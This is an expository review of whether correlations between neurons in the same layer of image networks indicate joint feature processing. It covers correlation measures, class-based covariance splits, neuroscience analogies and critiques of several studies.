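# Do correlations between neurons in the same layer show that they process features together?

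## What a correlation between two neurons measures

An artificial neural network for images is a function that takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a set of numbers, commonly one score for each kind of object the picture might show. It consists of many small computing units, called neurons, arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. When researchers run many pictures through a trained network and record the neurons' outputs, they find that some pairs in the same layer rise and fall together, some move in opposite directions, and some show no relation. Researchers usually summarize the relation between two neurons with a correlation, a single number between −1 and 1.

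A high correlation between two neurons can have several causes. The network may process their features together, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as an edge, a texture or a dog's snout. The features may also simply occur in the same inputs. Dogs' eyes and snouts appear in the same photographs, so a neuron for eyes and a neuron for snouts would be correlated even if the network never combined the two features. The neurons may also be near copies of each other, or each may carry fragments of many features that the layer spreads over its neurons. Choosing among these explanations requires attention to what the correlation is computed from.

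### From pixels to activations

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, a number learned in training, and adds the products and a constant to get its pre-activation. It then applies a simple function to the pre-activation to get its activation for a given picture. In image networks, this function is most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if a neuron with ReLU has weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 0, inputs of 3 and 4 give an activation of 2, while inputs of 1 and 4 give a pre-activation of −2 and so an activation of 0.

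Most image networks contain convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of the image. A single neuron in such a layer, usually called a channel, therefore produces a map of numbers for each picture. Researchers usually average this map over its positions to get one activation per picture. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) instead counted every position in every picture as a separate sample. They trained four networks modelled on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The first layer of these networks has 96 channels, each with 55 × 55 positions. A small example after the formula will show why the choice of sample matters.

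### Covariance and Pearson's r

Take two neurons, A and B, and a set of pictures. For each picture, note how far A's activation lies above or below A's mean, do the same for B, and multiply the two deviations. The average of these products is the covariance:

cov(A, B) = average of (A − mean of A) × (B − mean of B)

It comes out positive if the neurons tend to be above their means on the same pictures, and negative if one tends to be above when the other is below. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, so that doubling every activation of A doubles the covariance. Pearson's r removes the scale by dividing by the two standard deviations:

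r = cov(A, B) / (standard deviation of A × standard deviation of B)

Li and colleagues computed this within-network correlation for every pair of neurons in a layer, and chose it because it does not depend on scale.

Suppose a map has three positions. On one picture, channel A gives 3, 0, 0 and channel B gives 0, 3, 0. On a second picture, both give all zeros. Averaged over positions, both channels read 1 on the first picture and 0 on the second, so r is 1. If each position is treated as a separate data point instead, r is −0.2, because the channels are never active in the same place. Both values are correct, but the first measures whether the channels are active on the same pictures, and the second measures whether they are active at the same positions.

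The gap arises because the covariance of two averaged channels is the mean of the covariances over all pairs of positions, including A at the top left with B at the bottom right. These distant pairs are not negligible. *Understanding the Distributions of Aggregation Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that different positions in the last convolutional layer are correlated, both within a channel and between channels. It also reports that ignoring the covariances between averaged channels led to a severe underestimate of how much the network's outputs vary. One would expect this from how variances add, since small correlations between many pairs can have a large combined effect. If a neuron in the next layer sums 256 channels with equal weights and equal variances, and every pair has an r of 0.1, the variance of the sum is 26.5 times what it would be if the channels were uncorrelated.

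Pearson's r also measures only straight-line relations. If neuron A's activation is 0, 1 and 2 for dark, medium and bright pictures, and neuron B's is 0, 1 and 0, both carry information about brightness, and A's activation determines B's exactly, yet r is 0. Li and colleagues, who matched neurons across separately trained networks, repeated part of their work with mutual information, a measure that detects any statistical dependence. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same. This is reassuring about strong correlations, but it is weaker evidence about pairs with an r near zero, which could still have a curved relation.

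### Where a correlation within a layer comes from

The University of British Columbia's *Lecture Notes, Week 12* define a layer as a collection of neurons that share the same inputs. In a standard feedforward network, where numbers flow only from earlier layers to later ones, these neurons have no connections to one another. Each computes its activation from the layer's inputs without using the other neurons' activations. So at inference, when the network is in use and its weights no longer change, one neuron in the layer cannot affect another's activation. Any correlation between them has to come from the inputs, by way of the weights.

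*Mechanisms of dimensionality reduction and decorrelation in deep neural networks* (2017) gives a formula for this dependence, which derives the covariances of a layer's pre-activations from its weights and the covariances of the previous layer. The paper uses the formula in a theory of networks with random weights, but it holds for any weights. The following cases illustrate it with two upstream neurons, X and Y, which are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1.

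- If A adds X and Y while B takes X alone, the two pre-activations have an r of 0.71.
- If A adds X and Y while B subtracts Y from X, r is 0, although both neurons draw on exactly the same two inputs.
- If A takes X alone and B takes Y alone, r is whatever the correlation between X and Y happens to be. Change the pictures so that X and Y correlate at 0.8, and A and B correlate at 0.8 too, with no upstream neuron in common.

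ReLU then changes these correlations somewhat because it sets negative values to zero. In the third case, the correlation went from 0 to 0.8 while the weights stayed the same, so r always depends on the set of pictures as well as the two neurons.

The main exception to the rule that neurons in a layer do not affect one another is normalisation across the layer. The networks that Li and colleagues trained include local response normalisation, which scales a channel down when neighbouring channels are active at the same position. Layer normalisation, common in newer designs, subtracts the average over all the layer's neurons from each of them and then rescales the result. The normalised activations must then sum to zero on every input, and this alone forces the average correlation below zero. For n neurons of equal variance, the average is −1/(n − 1), or about −0.11 in a layer of ten and −0.004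 in a layer of 256. Batch normalisation is not an exception, because at inference it shifts and scales each channel by stored constants. Other exceptions are layers with recurrent connections and designs that rescale each channel according to a summary of all the channels.

Designers can also build correlation into a network. *Convolutional Neural Networks Regularized by Correlated Noise* (2018) describes a network, modelled loosely on the visual cortex, with random noise that is correlated between every pair of units in a layer. The strength of the correlation depends on how far apart the units are and how similar their weights are. Anyone interpreting a correlation in such a network needs to know that the added noise produces part of it.

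All this applies to a network after training. During training, neurons in the same layer do influence one another, because each neuron's weight updates depend on the error of the whole network. Two neurons may have ended up with similar or complementary weights for that reason. Their correlation at inference might result from this influence, but a single r is not enough to distinguish that cause from the others.

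### Three meanings of "processed together"

The claim that two neurons process features jointly can mean at least three things.

"Processing features together" can mean that the neurons draw on the same upstream features. This is trivially true in a fully connected layer, where every neuron receives every output of the previous layer, so the claim is informative only if it means that both neurons give substantial weight to the same features. The cases with X and Y show that r is an unreliable guide even then, since two neurons can have an r of 0 when they share all their inputs and an r of 0.8 when they share none.

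It can also mean shared representation, where both neurons carry information about the same feature. If one neuron's activity rises with the amount of fur in a picture and another's falls, they share a representation even though their r is strongly negative. The two brightness neurons above share one with an r of 0. A neuron for snouts and a neuron for collars may correlate because dogs wear collars, and each then carries some statistical information about the other's feature. Whether that counts as representing the feature depends on how strictly one defines "represent", and people who define it differently can easily misunderstand each other.

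The strongest meaning of "process features together" is joint computation, where the effect of one neuron on the output depends on the activation of the other. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1, and a neuron in the next layer adds them, subtracts 1.5 and applies ReLU. It is active only if both are 1, so raising A from 0 to 1 changes its output when B is 1 but not when B is 0. This is joint computation even if A and B are independent and their correlation, r, is 0. Without the subtraction, the next neuron would just add A and B. Each would contribute the same amount whatever the other's activation, so there would be no joint computation at that neuron, even if A and B were identical on every picture and r were 1.

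Joint computation concerns what happens downstream of the two neurons, but the correlation r is computed only from their activations, not from the weights that lead onward. Detecting joint computation requires an intervention such as ablation, which removes a neuron's contribution to see what changes. A correlation may still suggest which neurons to test.

### Splitting the covariance by class

Image networks usually learn from labelled pictures, and pictures of one class (dogs, say) resemble each other. The covariance between two neurons can be separated exactly into a part that reflects differences between classes and a part that reflects differences among pictures of the same class.

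Write A's deviation from its overall mean as a sum of two steps: from the overall mean to the mean of the picture's class, and from the class mean to the picture itself. Do the same for B. Multiplying the two sums gives four products. Two of them pair a class-level step of one neuron with a picture-level step of the other. Within a class the class-level step is constant, and the picture-level steps average to zero because they are deviations from that class's own mean, so both mixed products vanish in the average. What remains is

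total covariance = average within-class covariance + covariance of the class means

where each class counts in proportion to its share of the pictures. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, use this identity for all pairs of neurons at once, in the form of matrices. With A in both places it splits a neuron's variance in the same way.

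The examples use two equally common classes, dogs and cats, and every neuron has a variance of 1 within each class. In the first example, neuron A has class means of 1 and 3, neuron B has class means of 2 and 6, and the two do not covary within either class. A's class means lie 1 below and 1 above its overall mean of 2, and B's lie 2 below and 2 above its overall mean of 4, so the covariance of the class means is 1 × 2 = 2. A's total variance is 1 + 1 = 2 and B's is 1 + 4 = 5, so r = 2/√10, or 0.63. The neurons look strongly related across all the pictures, even though they are uncorrelated among dogs alone and among cats alone.

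In the second example, A again has class means of 1 and 3, B has class means of 2 and 3, and the covariance within each class is −0.5. The covariance of the class means is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The two parts cancel, so the total r is 0. The neurons move in opposite directions within each class and their class means rise together, but someone who saw only the total r would conclude that they are unrelated.

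In a third pair, A and B each have the same mean in both classes, but their covariance is 0.8 in one class and −0.8 in the other. The total covariance is again 0, because the class means do not differ and the within-class covariances average to zero. Even the average within-class covariance does not show the strong pattern in each class.

These cases make trouble for the phrase "class-conditioned correlation", which could refer to any row of this table except the first.

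| Measurement | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| r over all pictures | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| r over the pictures of one class | 0 in both classes | −0.5 in both classes | 0.8 in one, −0.8 in the other |
| r of the class means | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| Average within-class covariance, divided by the total standard deviations | 0 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Covariance of class means, divided by the total standard deviations | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0 |

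For the second pair, "the class-conditioned correlation" could legitimately be reported as −0.5, −0.32, 0.32 or 1. The r of the class means is 1 partly because there are only two classes, and a straight line always passes through two points. The covariances in the last two rows add up to the covariance in the first. The r's do not add up this way because each has its own denominator, but they would if all three covariances were divided by the same number.

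How much the class means and the within-class variation each contribute to the total depends on how far apart the classes are compared with the spread inside them, and that ratio changes during training. Papyan and colleagues trained 480 models of three designs on seven image datasets, and kept training after the networks had stopped making errors on their training pictures. The within-class variation in the last layer before the output shrank towards zero. In that layer, r over all training pictures therefore approaches the r of the class means. The within-class r can still be large, since Pearson's r ignores scale, but it then describes only a very small part of the variation.

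In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) call the between-class covariance the signal and the within-class covariance the noise. These names make sense when the question is how well a layer separates the classes. They are less apt for describing what neurons represent, because the noise then includes a dog's pose, breed and surroundings, and some neurons may well respond to those. Grouping the pictures by brightness or background instead of class would also divide the total covariance into between-group and within-group parts, but the split would be different.

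### Signal and noise correlations in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have long used the terms signal and noise. A standard review, *Neural correlations, population coding and computation* (Averbeck, Latham and Pouget, 2006), starts from a cell's tuning curve, which is its average response to each of several stimuli over many presentations. Signal correlation is the correlation between two cells' average responses. Noise correlation is the correlation between their fluctuations around those averages across repeated presentations of the same stimulus. This is the same split as in the previous section, with classes as the stimuli and pictures as the presentations.

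The denominator is ambiguous here too. *Adaptation of retinal discriminability to natural scenes* divides both the signal and noise parts by the total variation, so they add up to approximately the total correlation. *Visual information is broadcast among cortical areas in discrete channels* divides each part by its own variation. For the second pair above, the first convention gives 0.32 for signal and −0.32 for noise, while the second gives 1 and −0.5.

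Neuroscientists have also proposed that correlated cells handle features together. According to the binding-by-synchrony hypothesis, cells that respond to parts of the same object fire in step, and this marks the parts as belonging together. If so, removing the synchrony from the recordings should remove information about which features belong to which object. Averbeck and colleagues describe a test by Golledge and colleagues, who shuffled the presentations so that each cell kept its own responses but lost its timing relative to the others. The shuffling removed little of this information, which Averbeck and colleagues count as evidence against the hypothesis. The result doesn't directly apply to image networks because it comes from brain cells, but it shows that a correlation can be real and still add little information about which features belong together.

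Noise correlations between neurons have no counterpart in an ordinary trained image network. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021), in *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, define noise as any variation in a cell's response when an experimenter repeats exactly the same stimulus, even if a deterministic process elsewhere in the brain causes it. An ordinary trained network has no such variation, because the same picture always produces the same activations. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) therefore had to add artificial noise to the models' activations to compare them fairly with recordings from monkeys. Measuring noise correlations also requires recording both cells simultaneously, as *Population Coding and Correlated Variability in Electrosensory Pathways* points out, whereas a researcher can record two neurons in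 a fixed network in separate runs on the same images and get the same data.

By the neuroscientists' definition, then, all the correlation in a fixed network is signal correlation. Each picture is a stimulus, and the network responds to the same picture the same way every time, so the noise part is zero. The apparent noise within the class of dogs comes from differences between the dog pictures.

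A correlation within one class of images is weaker evidence about wiring than a correlation between brain cells under an identical stimulus. When two brain cells fluctuate together under an identical stimulus, the stimulus cannot be the reason. *A unified view on weakly correlated recurrent networks* lists common input from shared upstream cells, direct connections between the two cells, and common external signals as other causes. Holding the class fixed in an image network rules out much less, because the pictures still vary. If dogs on grass tend to be running and dogs on carpets tend to be lying down, a neuron for grass and a neuron for outstretched legs will correlate within the class of dogs, even if they share no upstream features in the network.

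In a simple model that Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke work through, 100 independent cells distinguish two stimuli with a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, and a correlation of 0.1 between every pair cuts the ratio to 9. With that correlation, increasing the number of cells to 1,000 raises the ratio only to 10, because noise that the cells share does not average out. In an image network, by contrast, the variation within a class may include information that a later layer uses, such as the difference between a puppy and an old dog, so correlations in that variation may not do the same kind of damage.

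Networks that contain random noise by design have a closer counterpart to noise correlation. *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks (2026)* trained small networks of this kind on handwritten digits, with two to four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Fluctuations that started in earlier layers produced correlations between neurons in the same later layer, even though no common noise was fed to that layer, and the effect grew with depth. When the picture is fixed, these correlations can only come from the noise and the paths it travels, so they are better evidence of shared input than any correlations measured by varying the pictures.

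## Positive, negative and near-zero correlations found in image networks

Most researchers who have measured correlations within a layer did so for another purpose, such as matching neurons between networks, reducing overfitting or estimating how much information a layer holds. They found strongly correlated pairs in several networks, which is compatible with their finding that correlations in wide layers average close to zero. Strong negative correlations are harder to get, mostly for arithmetic reasons.

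### Groups of correlated neurons in ImageNet classifiers

Li and colleagues computed r for the pairs of neurons in each layer of their AlexNet-style networks, using the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The five convolutional layers have between 96 and 384 channels, and the next two layers, which are fully connected, have 4,096 neurons each. They show the first layer's matrices of r as greyscale images, with the lowest r in black and the highest in white. The images show that r varies between pairs, but not what share of pairs lies above 0.5 or below −0.5.

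Their clustering shows the positive correlations more concretely. They pooled the neurons of two networks, linked two neurons if their r passed a threshold (0.2 in the second layer), and divided the neurons into groups with strong links within groups and weak links between them. This gave 43 groups in the first layer and 113 to 155 in each of the next four. One group contains four neurons from one network and three from the other that all respond to green objects. A later section discusses such repeated units. The number of groups depends partly on the method, which started with 40 groups in the first layer and 100 in the others and then split the large ones. A threshold of 0.2 is also low, and it excludes negative correlations. The mutual-information check does not make up for that exclusion, because it covered only matches between networks.

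### Hidden-unit covariance and overfitting

A network overfits when it does much better on its training pictures than on new ones. In *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2016) trained a convolutional network on between 5,000 and 40,000 pictures from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Training on more pictures reduced both the gap between training and validation accuracy and the total covariance between hidden neurons. Dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step, also reduced both. They attribute this to co-adaptation, in which neurons become highly correlated because they come to rely on one another to fit the training data. If they are right, correlation would result from a kind of joint processing.

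The measurement is weaker than this explanation needs, because it uses covariance instead of r. Their quantity, DeCov, is

DeCov = sum of squared covariances over all pairs of different neurons

Doubling every activation multiplies DeCov by 16 but leaves every correlation (r) unchanged. In the CIFAR-100 plots, the covariance axis runs from about 20 million to 60 million without dropout and from about 40,000 to 200,000 with it. Dropout would produce this drop without changing any correlation if it shrank the activations to somewhat less than a quarter of their size.

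Cogswell and colleagues then added DeCov to the training objective as a penalty, to find out whether lower covariance causes better generalisation. The results on CIFAR-100, in per cent, were:

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 99.77 | 38.52 | 61.25 |
| Dropout | 87.35 | 43.55 | 43.80 |
| DeCov penalty | 77.92 | 40.34 | 37.58 |
| Both | 72.53 | 45.10 | 27.43 |

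The covariance penalty alone cut the gap between training and test accuracy by about 24 points, but 22 of those came from lower training accuracy and only 2 from higher test accuracy. It did better on CIFAR-10, a similar image set with ten classes, where test accuracy rose from 75.24 to 79.72 per cent. Penalising covariance can therefore help a network generalise, but this doesn't establish that the correlated neurons had been relying on one another, because the penalty also pushes activations towards zero and changes the weights of every earlier layer.

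One of their experiments suggests a different source for the correlations. They placed two handwritten digits side by side and arranged the training set so that a left digit from 0 to 4 always came with a right digit from 5 to 9. The test set had no such rule. Only the pairing in the training pictures links the features of the two digits, but Cogswell and colleagues still expected the network to learn correlated features. The penalty raised test accuracy from 96.75 to 97.99 per cent on the right digit, which the rule affected more, and from 97.94 to 98.74 per cent on the left. This fits their expectation, but the evidence is indirect because they report only accuracy here.

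### Averages in narrow and wide layers

Jin, Yi and Huang (2022), in *Neuronal Correlation*, averaged the absolute value of r over all pairs of neurons in the last layer before the output. They trained three small fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found averages of about 0.22, 0.32 and 0.4. Networks with higher averages generalised worse. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 had lower averages.

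Jin and colleagues propose the average absolute correlation as an indicator of how well a network will generalise. But they compare only five designs, which differ in much besides their correlations. The three MNIST networks differ in depth and have 10, 40 and 30 neurons in their penultimate layers. The convolutional networks use another dataset and include pooling and dropout. Neural collapse, the shrinking of within-class variation described earlier, may also have contributed to the correlations, since it affects the penultimate layer and training lasted 10,000 passes through the data. The absolute value also discards the sign, so a layer in which every pair has an r of 0.3 gets the same score as a layer with two groups of neurons where r is 0.3 within each group and −0.3 between them.

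In a 2018 workshop paper, *On the Weak Neural Dependence Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues trained five-layer fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 5 to 1,000 neurons per layer. They estimated the average mutual information between pairs of neurons from 1,000 training pictures. In every layer except the last, the average fell to around 0.01 as the layers grew wider, and a width above 200 was usually enough. Their estimator also gives about 0.01 for independent samples, so they describe the neurons as nearly independent. This seems to contradict Jin and colleagues' numbers, but the layers Jin and colleagues measured have at most 40 neurons, so width may account for the difference.

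Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that the mutual information between any two neurons in a hidden layer goes to zero as the layer widens. It has three steps:

1. Before training, the weights are random and independent, so any two neurons are independent.
2. Training cannot raise their mutual information by more than it changes the entropy of a single neuron, which is a measure of how unpredictable its activation is.
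3. In a very wide layer no single neuron matters much, so its entropy stays the same, and the mutual information stays at zero.

The third step is an assumption that held in their fully connected networks, but in a pilot with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 it did not seem to apply to the two fully connected layers they tested. In the first step, the neurons are independent across random draws of the weights, but correlating two neurons over a set of pictures means holding the weights fixed. If one upstream neuron carries nearly all the variance in a layer's input, any two neurons in that layer with substantial weights on it will have an r near 1 or −1 before ReLU, however wide the layer is. The case for near-independence therefore rests on the simulations, which cover fully connected networks on simple datasets.

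### Strong pairs behind a near-zero average

The average correlation in a layer can be near zero even when a minority of pairs are strongly correlated, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons. For example, suppose a layer of 256 neurons is made up of 64 groups of four, with a correlation of 0.9 within each group and 0 between groups. Every neuron then has three near copies. But each group contains only six pairs, so 384 of the layer's 32,640 pairs are strongly correlated, and the average correlation is about 0.01.

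The same goes for the averages that Zhang and colleagues report. For two normally distributed neurons, mutual information and r are related by

mutual information = −½ ln(1 − r²)

so an r of 0.8 gives 0.51. If 1 per cent of the pairs in a layer had an r of 0.8 and the rest were independent, the average would rise by only 0.005. That is hard to see on their plots, whose vertical axes run to 2 or more. An average of 0.01 could equally come from a layer in which every pair has an r of 0.14 or −0.14. To tell these layers apart one needs the whole distribution of r, or at least each neuron's strongest partners.

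Even in a layer with no strongly correlated pairs, neurons can be predictable from the others taken together. *CORP* (2026) gives an example from vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches, represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token, and process each token separately in small fully connected networks called MLP layers. The paper describes a method that removes neurons and adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the loss. Removing half the MLP neurons of DeiT-Huge, a transformer with 632 million parameters, lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 84.97 to 84.09 per cent. In the much smaller DeiT-Tiny, accuracy fell from 72.02 to 55.43 per cent.

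In a third model, DeiT-Large, the adjustment recovered 47 per cent of what removing neurons had taken from the MLP layers, measured as a sum of squares on images not used to fit the adjustment. If this is read as the share of a removed neuron's variance that the remaining neurons can predict, then 2,000 remaining neurons, uncorrelated with each other, could reach it with an r of only about 0.015 each. Someone looking only at pairs would conclude that the removed neuron was unrelated to the others.

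### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations for individual pairs of channels. The researchers built a system that lets users ask about a network's neurons in plain language. One of their networks is a small convolutional classifier for CIFAR-10 with 32, 64 and 128 channels in its three layers. They averaged each channel over positions and computed r over 10,000 test images. Filter 0 in the first layer has an r above 0.7 with four of the layer's 31 other channels, and the three highest values are 0.75, 0.74 and 0.71.

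Chouman and colleagues label a pair of neurons "synergistic" if their correlation (r) is above 0.7, "antagonistic" if it is below −0.5, and "independent" otherwise. They state that the labels describe statistical co-activation, not causal mechanisms, but the labels are easy to misread. A pair with an r of 0.69 counts as independent even though the two neurons are strongly correlated. In information theory, synergy means that two neurons together carry information that neither carries alone, whereas a very high r more often points to redundancy.

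Their second image network, a variational autoencoder, has much stronger correlations. It compresses pictures of celebrities' faces into a set of numbers and reconstructs the pictures from them. Over 1,000 pictures, one of its 512 compressed dimensions has a correlation above 0.9 with 156 others, nearly a third of the layer. Chouman and colleagues flag this dimension as redundant and suggest pruning. This is a single documented example, and because they averaged over positions, dimensions that look like copies may still differ in where they are active. But it is a counterexample to any general claim that neurons in a wide layer are nearly independent.

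Recent studies of vision transformers differ in what they treat as one sample, which affects what r means, as it did for positions in a convolutional layer. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) correlates neurons in the same layer across the tokens of a single input, so a high r means two neurons are active on the same patches or words. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) pools tokens over a whole dataset, but it compares neurons in two different models. Neither paper's r values are comparable with those computed over whole pictures.

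Nguyen and Cheung (2026), in *Dissecting Representation Structure in Vision Transformers*, also worked with one picture at a time, using untrained transformers. In one set of features inside the attention layers, they found that most of the variation lay along a few directions, which means that many of the features were linearly dependent. Random weights produced this dependence, so it can't be a sign of learned processing. Researchers who find a similar pattern after training should first check how much of it was there before training.

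Nguyen and Cheung also report that the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which is low when features are redundant, predicts test accuracy across 1,000 designs. The rank correlations are about 0.8 for several kinds of feature. But they calculated these figures after reducing each set of features to a single vector, and the correlation matrix of one vector is the number 1. Going by their formulas, the prediction must come from something else, perhaps the factor that scales the result to the size of the layer.

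Two studies use r in convolutional networks, but their methods limit what one can conclude about the sign or origin of the correlations. *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (2025) maps a network using the absolute value of r, so the map does not distinguish negative correlations from positive ones. *Beyond topography* (2025) arranges 121 neurons in a grid and trains neighbours to have similar weights or similar activations. It then measures the correlations between neighbours, but the training objective is itself a cause of these correlations.

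### Why strong negative correlations are hard to get

ReLU never outputs a negative number, and many neurons output zero on most inputs. This puts a limit on how negative r can be. Take two neurons that are either on (1) or off (0), each on for a share p of the inputs and never both on together. Their product is always 0, so their covariance is 0 − p × p = −p². Each has a variance of p(1 − p). Dividing one by the other gives

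r = −p² / (p(1 − p)) = −p / (1 − p)

| Share of inputs on which each neuron is on | r if they are never on together |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.33 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | −0.11 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.001 | −0.001 |

The neurons in every row are never on together, but for rare features r is practically zero. Under the thresholds of Chouman and colleagues, two such neurons could never count as antagonistic if each is on for less than a third of the inputs. More data would not help much either. Two unrelated neurons that are each on for one input in 1,000 would both be on about once in a million inputs, so 50,000 pictures are too few to distinguish exclusion from independence.

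The limit extends to graded activations. If neither neuron is ever negative, the average of their product is at least zero, and so

r ≥ −(mean of A / standard deviation of A) × (mean of B / standard deviation of B)

A neuron that is mostly silent has a mean well below its standard deviation, so the lower bound on the correlation between two such neurons is close to zero. After averaging over positions, however, filter 0 in the network of Chouman and colleagues has a mean of 0.128 and a standard deviation of 0.048. For two channels like it, the bound is about −7, which is no restriction because a correlation can't go below −1. The same two channels may therefore be able to reach a correlation of −1 when averaged over each picture, but unable to get far below zero when every position counts as a sample.

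Positive correlations have no such limit, since two neurons that activate only on the same one input in 1,000 have an r of 1. A layer of sparse neurons should therefore have a long tail of positive correlations and hardly any strong negative ones, even if the network keeps as many features apart as it activates together. The lopsided distribution would then result from sparse activations, and it wouldn't be evidence that neurons rarely oppose each other.

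### Correlations that arise by chance

A layer of 512 neurons has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs, so some will correlate by chance. If two neurons are independent and roughly normally distributed, their measured r varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n for n pictures. With 100 pictures the standard deviation is 0.1, so an r of 0.3 is three standard deviations from zero. An r that large is rare for any one pair, but among 130,816 independent pairs we would expect some to reach it by chance.

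| Pictures | Pairs expected beyond 0.3 or −0.3 | Absolute r that about one pair exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 4,500 | 0.57 |
| 100 | about 300 | 0.43 |
| 200 | about 2 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | practically none | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | practically none | 0.04 |

Chance cannot plausibly explain the correlations of 0.7 and above in Chouman and colleagues' classifier, which were measured over 10,000 pictures. It is a serious problem within a single class, where there are fewer pictures. The ImageNet validation set has only 50 per class, few enough that a layer of 512 unrelated neurons would produce thousands of apparently correlated pairs. Chance also inflates the average absolute correlation, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel. For independent neurons, this average is about 0.08 with 100 pictures and 0.008 with 10,000.

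Counting each position or token as a sample overstates n, the number of independent samples. The first layer of the networks of Li and colleagues has 3,025 positions, which gives about 151 million samples over the validation set. But neighbouring positions cover overlapping parts of the same image, so they are far from independent, and using n = 151 million in the formula would understate the scatter.

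The calculation also fails for sparse neurons, because their activations are far from normally distributed. Suppose each of the 512 neurons is on for exactly one of 1,000 pictures, chosen at random. Any two neurons have a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a picture, so about 131 pairs will have an r of exactly 1, even though the table above implies that chance correlations should be not much above 0.14. A better method is to shuffle each neuron's activations separately across the pictures and recompute all the correlations. The shuffled neurons are as sparse as the real ones but unrelated to each other, so the number of strong pairs among them shows how many to expect by chance.

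## The case that correlated neurons process features together

Neurons in the same layer normally cannot affect one another after training, so if correlated neurons work together, the reason must lie in training. Two neurons that help with the same decision may receive similar weight adjustments and end up drawing on the same upstream features or handling parts of the same task. Either outcome can make their activations rise and fall together. If this happens throughout a layer, the correlations in that layer show which neurons work together.

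On this view, even if eyes and snouts correlate only because dogs have both, their co-occurrence is a reason to expect the network to process them together. A later neuron that adds up evidence for eyes, snouts and fur detects dogs better than one that relies on any of them alone, so training favours combining features that occur together. Neurons that are active on the same pictures can also jointly push a downstream neuron past a threshold that none of them would reach alone.

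If correlated neurons process features together, correlated groups should form as a network learns its task, and removing different members of a group should harm the same abilities. A group's joint activity should also affect neurons downstream. Researchers have looked for evidence of all three predictions, with mixed results.

### "Entanglement" in a malaria classifier

*QIXAI* (Willis, 2024) borrows the term "entanglement" from quantum physics to describe dependence between channels in a convolutional network that detects malaria parasites in images. Willis measured it as the mutual information between channels of the first convolutional layer and channels of the second. He averaged each channel over positions, sorted the averages into 20 bins, and reported values of 0.0016 for the two layers as a whole, 0.7208 for the strongest pair of channels, and 0.6929 for one other pair. He concludes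 that the layers extract largely independent features, but that some channels depend on each other in a way analogous to quantum entanglement.

None of this concerns neurons in the same layer. Mutual information is never negative, so it can't show whether two channels rise together or move in opposite directions. The paper also lists no individual pairs near zero. Willis doesn't separate infected from uninfected samples or say how many pictures he used. He reports no controls for the entanglement result, such as shuffled activations, an untrained network, or ablation of the channels he calls entangled.

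The value of 0.0016 is hard to interpret. The network computes Conv2 from Conv1's output, so the second layer cannot be independent of the first. The value is probably low because the calculation puts all of a layer's channels into one long list before comparing the layers. At best, this pairs channel 5 of Conv1 with channel 5 of Conv2, which have no special relation.

The two high values may reflect real dependence. If the activations were normally distributed, 0.72 would correspond to an r of about 0.87 or −0.87. But the values are hard to interpret because the sample size is missing. If the activations filled the 20 bins evenly, two unrelated channels would score roughly 0.7 to 0.8 by chance over 250 pictures, but only about 0.02 over 10,000. The high values could also come from the two classes, since two channels that only separated infected from uninfected samples would score 0.693 if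 the classes were equal in size.

### Why the quantum word adds no evidence

Calling two neurons entangled suggests a bond beyond ordinary correlation. The word implies this because, in physics, measurements on entangled particles can correlate more strongly than any common cause would allow. Neurons in the same layer always have a common cause, the input picture. *When AI meets quantum information* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula, in which each layer is a fixed function of the one before, so the picture accounts for the neurons' correlation without any further bond.

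A standard test from physics makes the difference concrete. Take four neurons, A, A′, B and B′, and record each as 1 or −1 depending on whether it is above or below its mean. For every picture, consider

A × (B + B′) + A′ × (B − B′)

B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The expression is therefore 2 or −2 on every picture, and its average over any set of pictures lies between −2 and 2. With entangled particles, physicists can measure the four products in separate runs and get a total of up to about 2.83. The total for neurons in an ordinary network can never exceed 2, however high r is.

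Some researchers in machine learning use "entanglement" more strictly. *A Tensor Network Framework for Interpretable Graph Analysis of Brain Networks* (2026) uses a model with the mathematical form of a quantum state, in which each input feature is encoded as a qubit, the quantum version of a bit. Entanglement entropy measures how strongly one feature is tied to all the others in the model, from 0 to a maximum of about 0.693. *Deep Learning and Quantum Entanglement* (2017) starts from a formal match between a type of convolutional network and the wave function of many particles. It uses physicists' measures of entanglement to describe which correlations between inputs, such as pixels, the network can model. Neither definition concerns whether two neurons in an image classifier work together.

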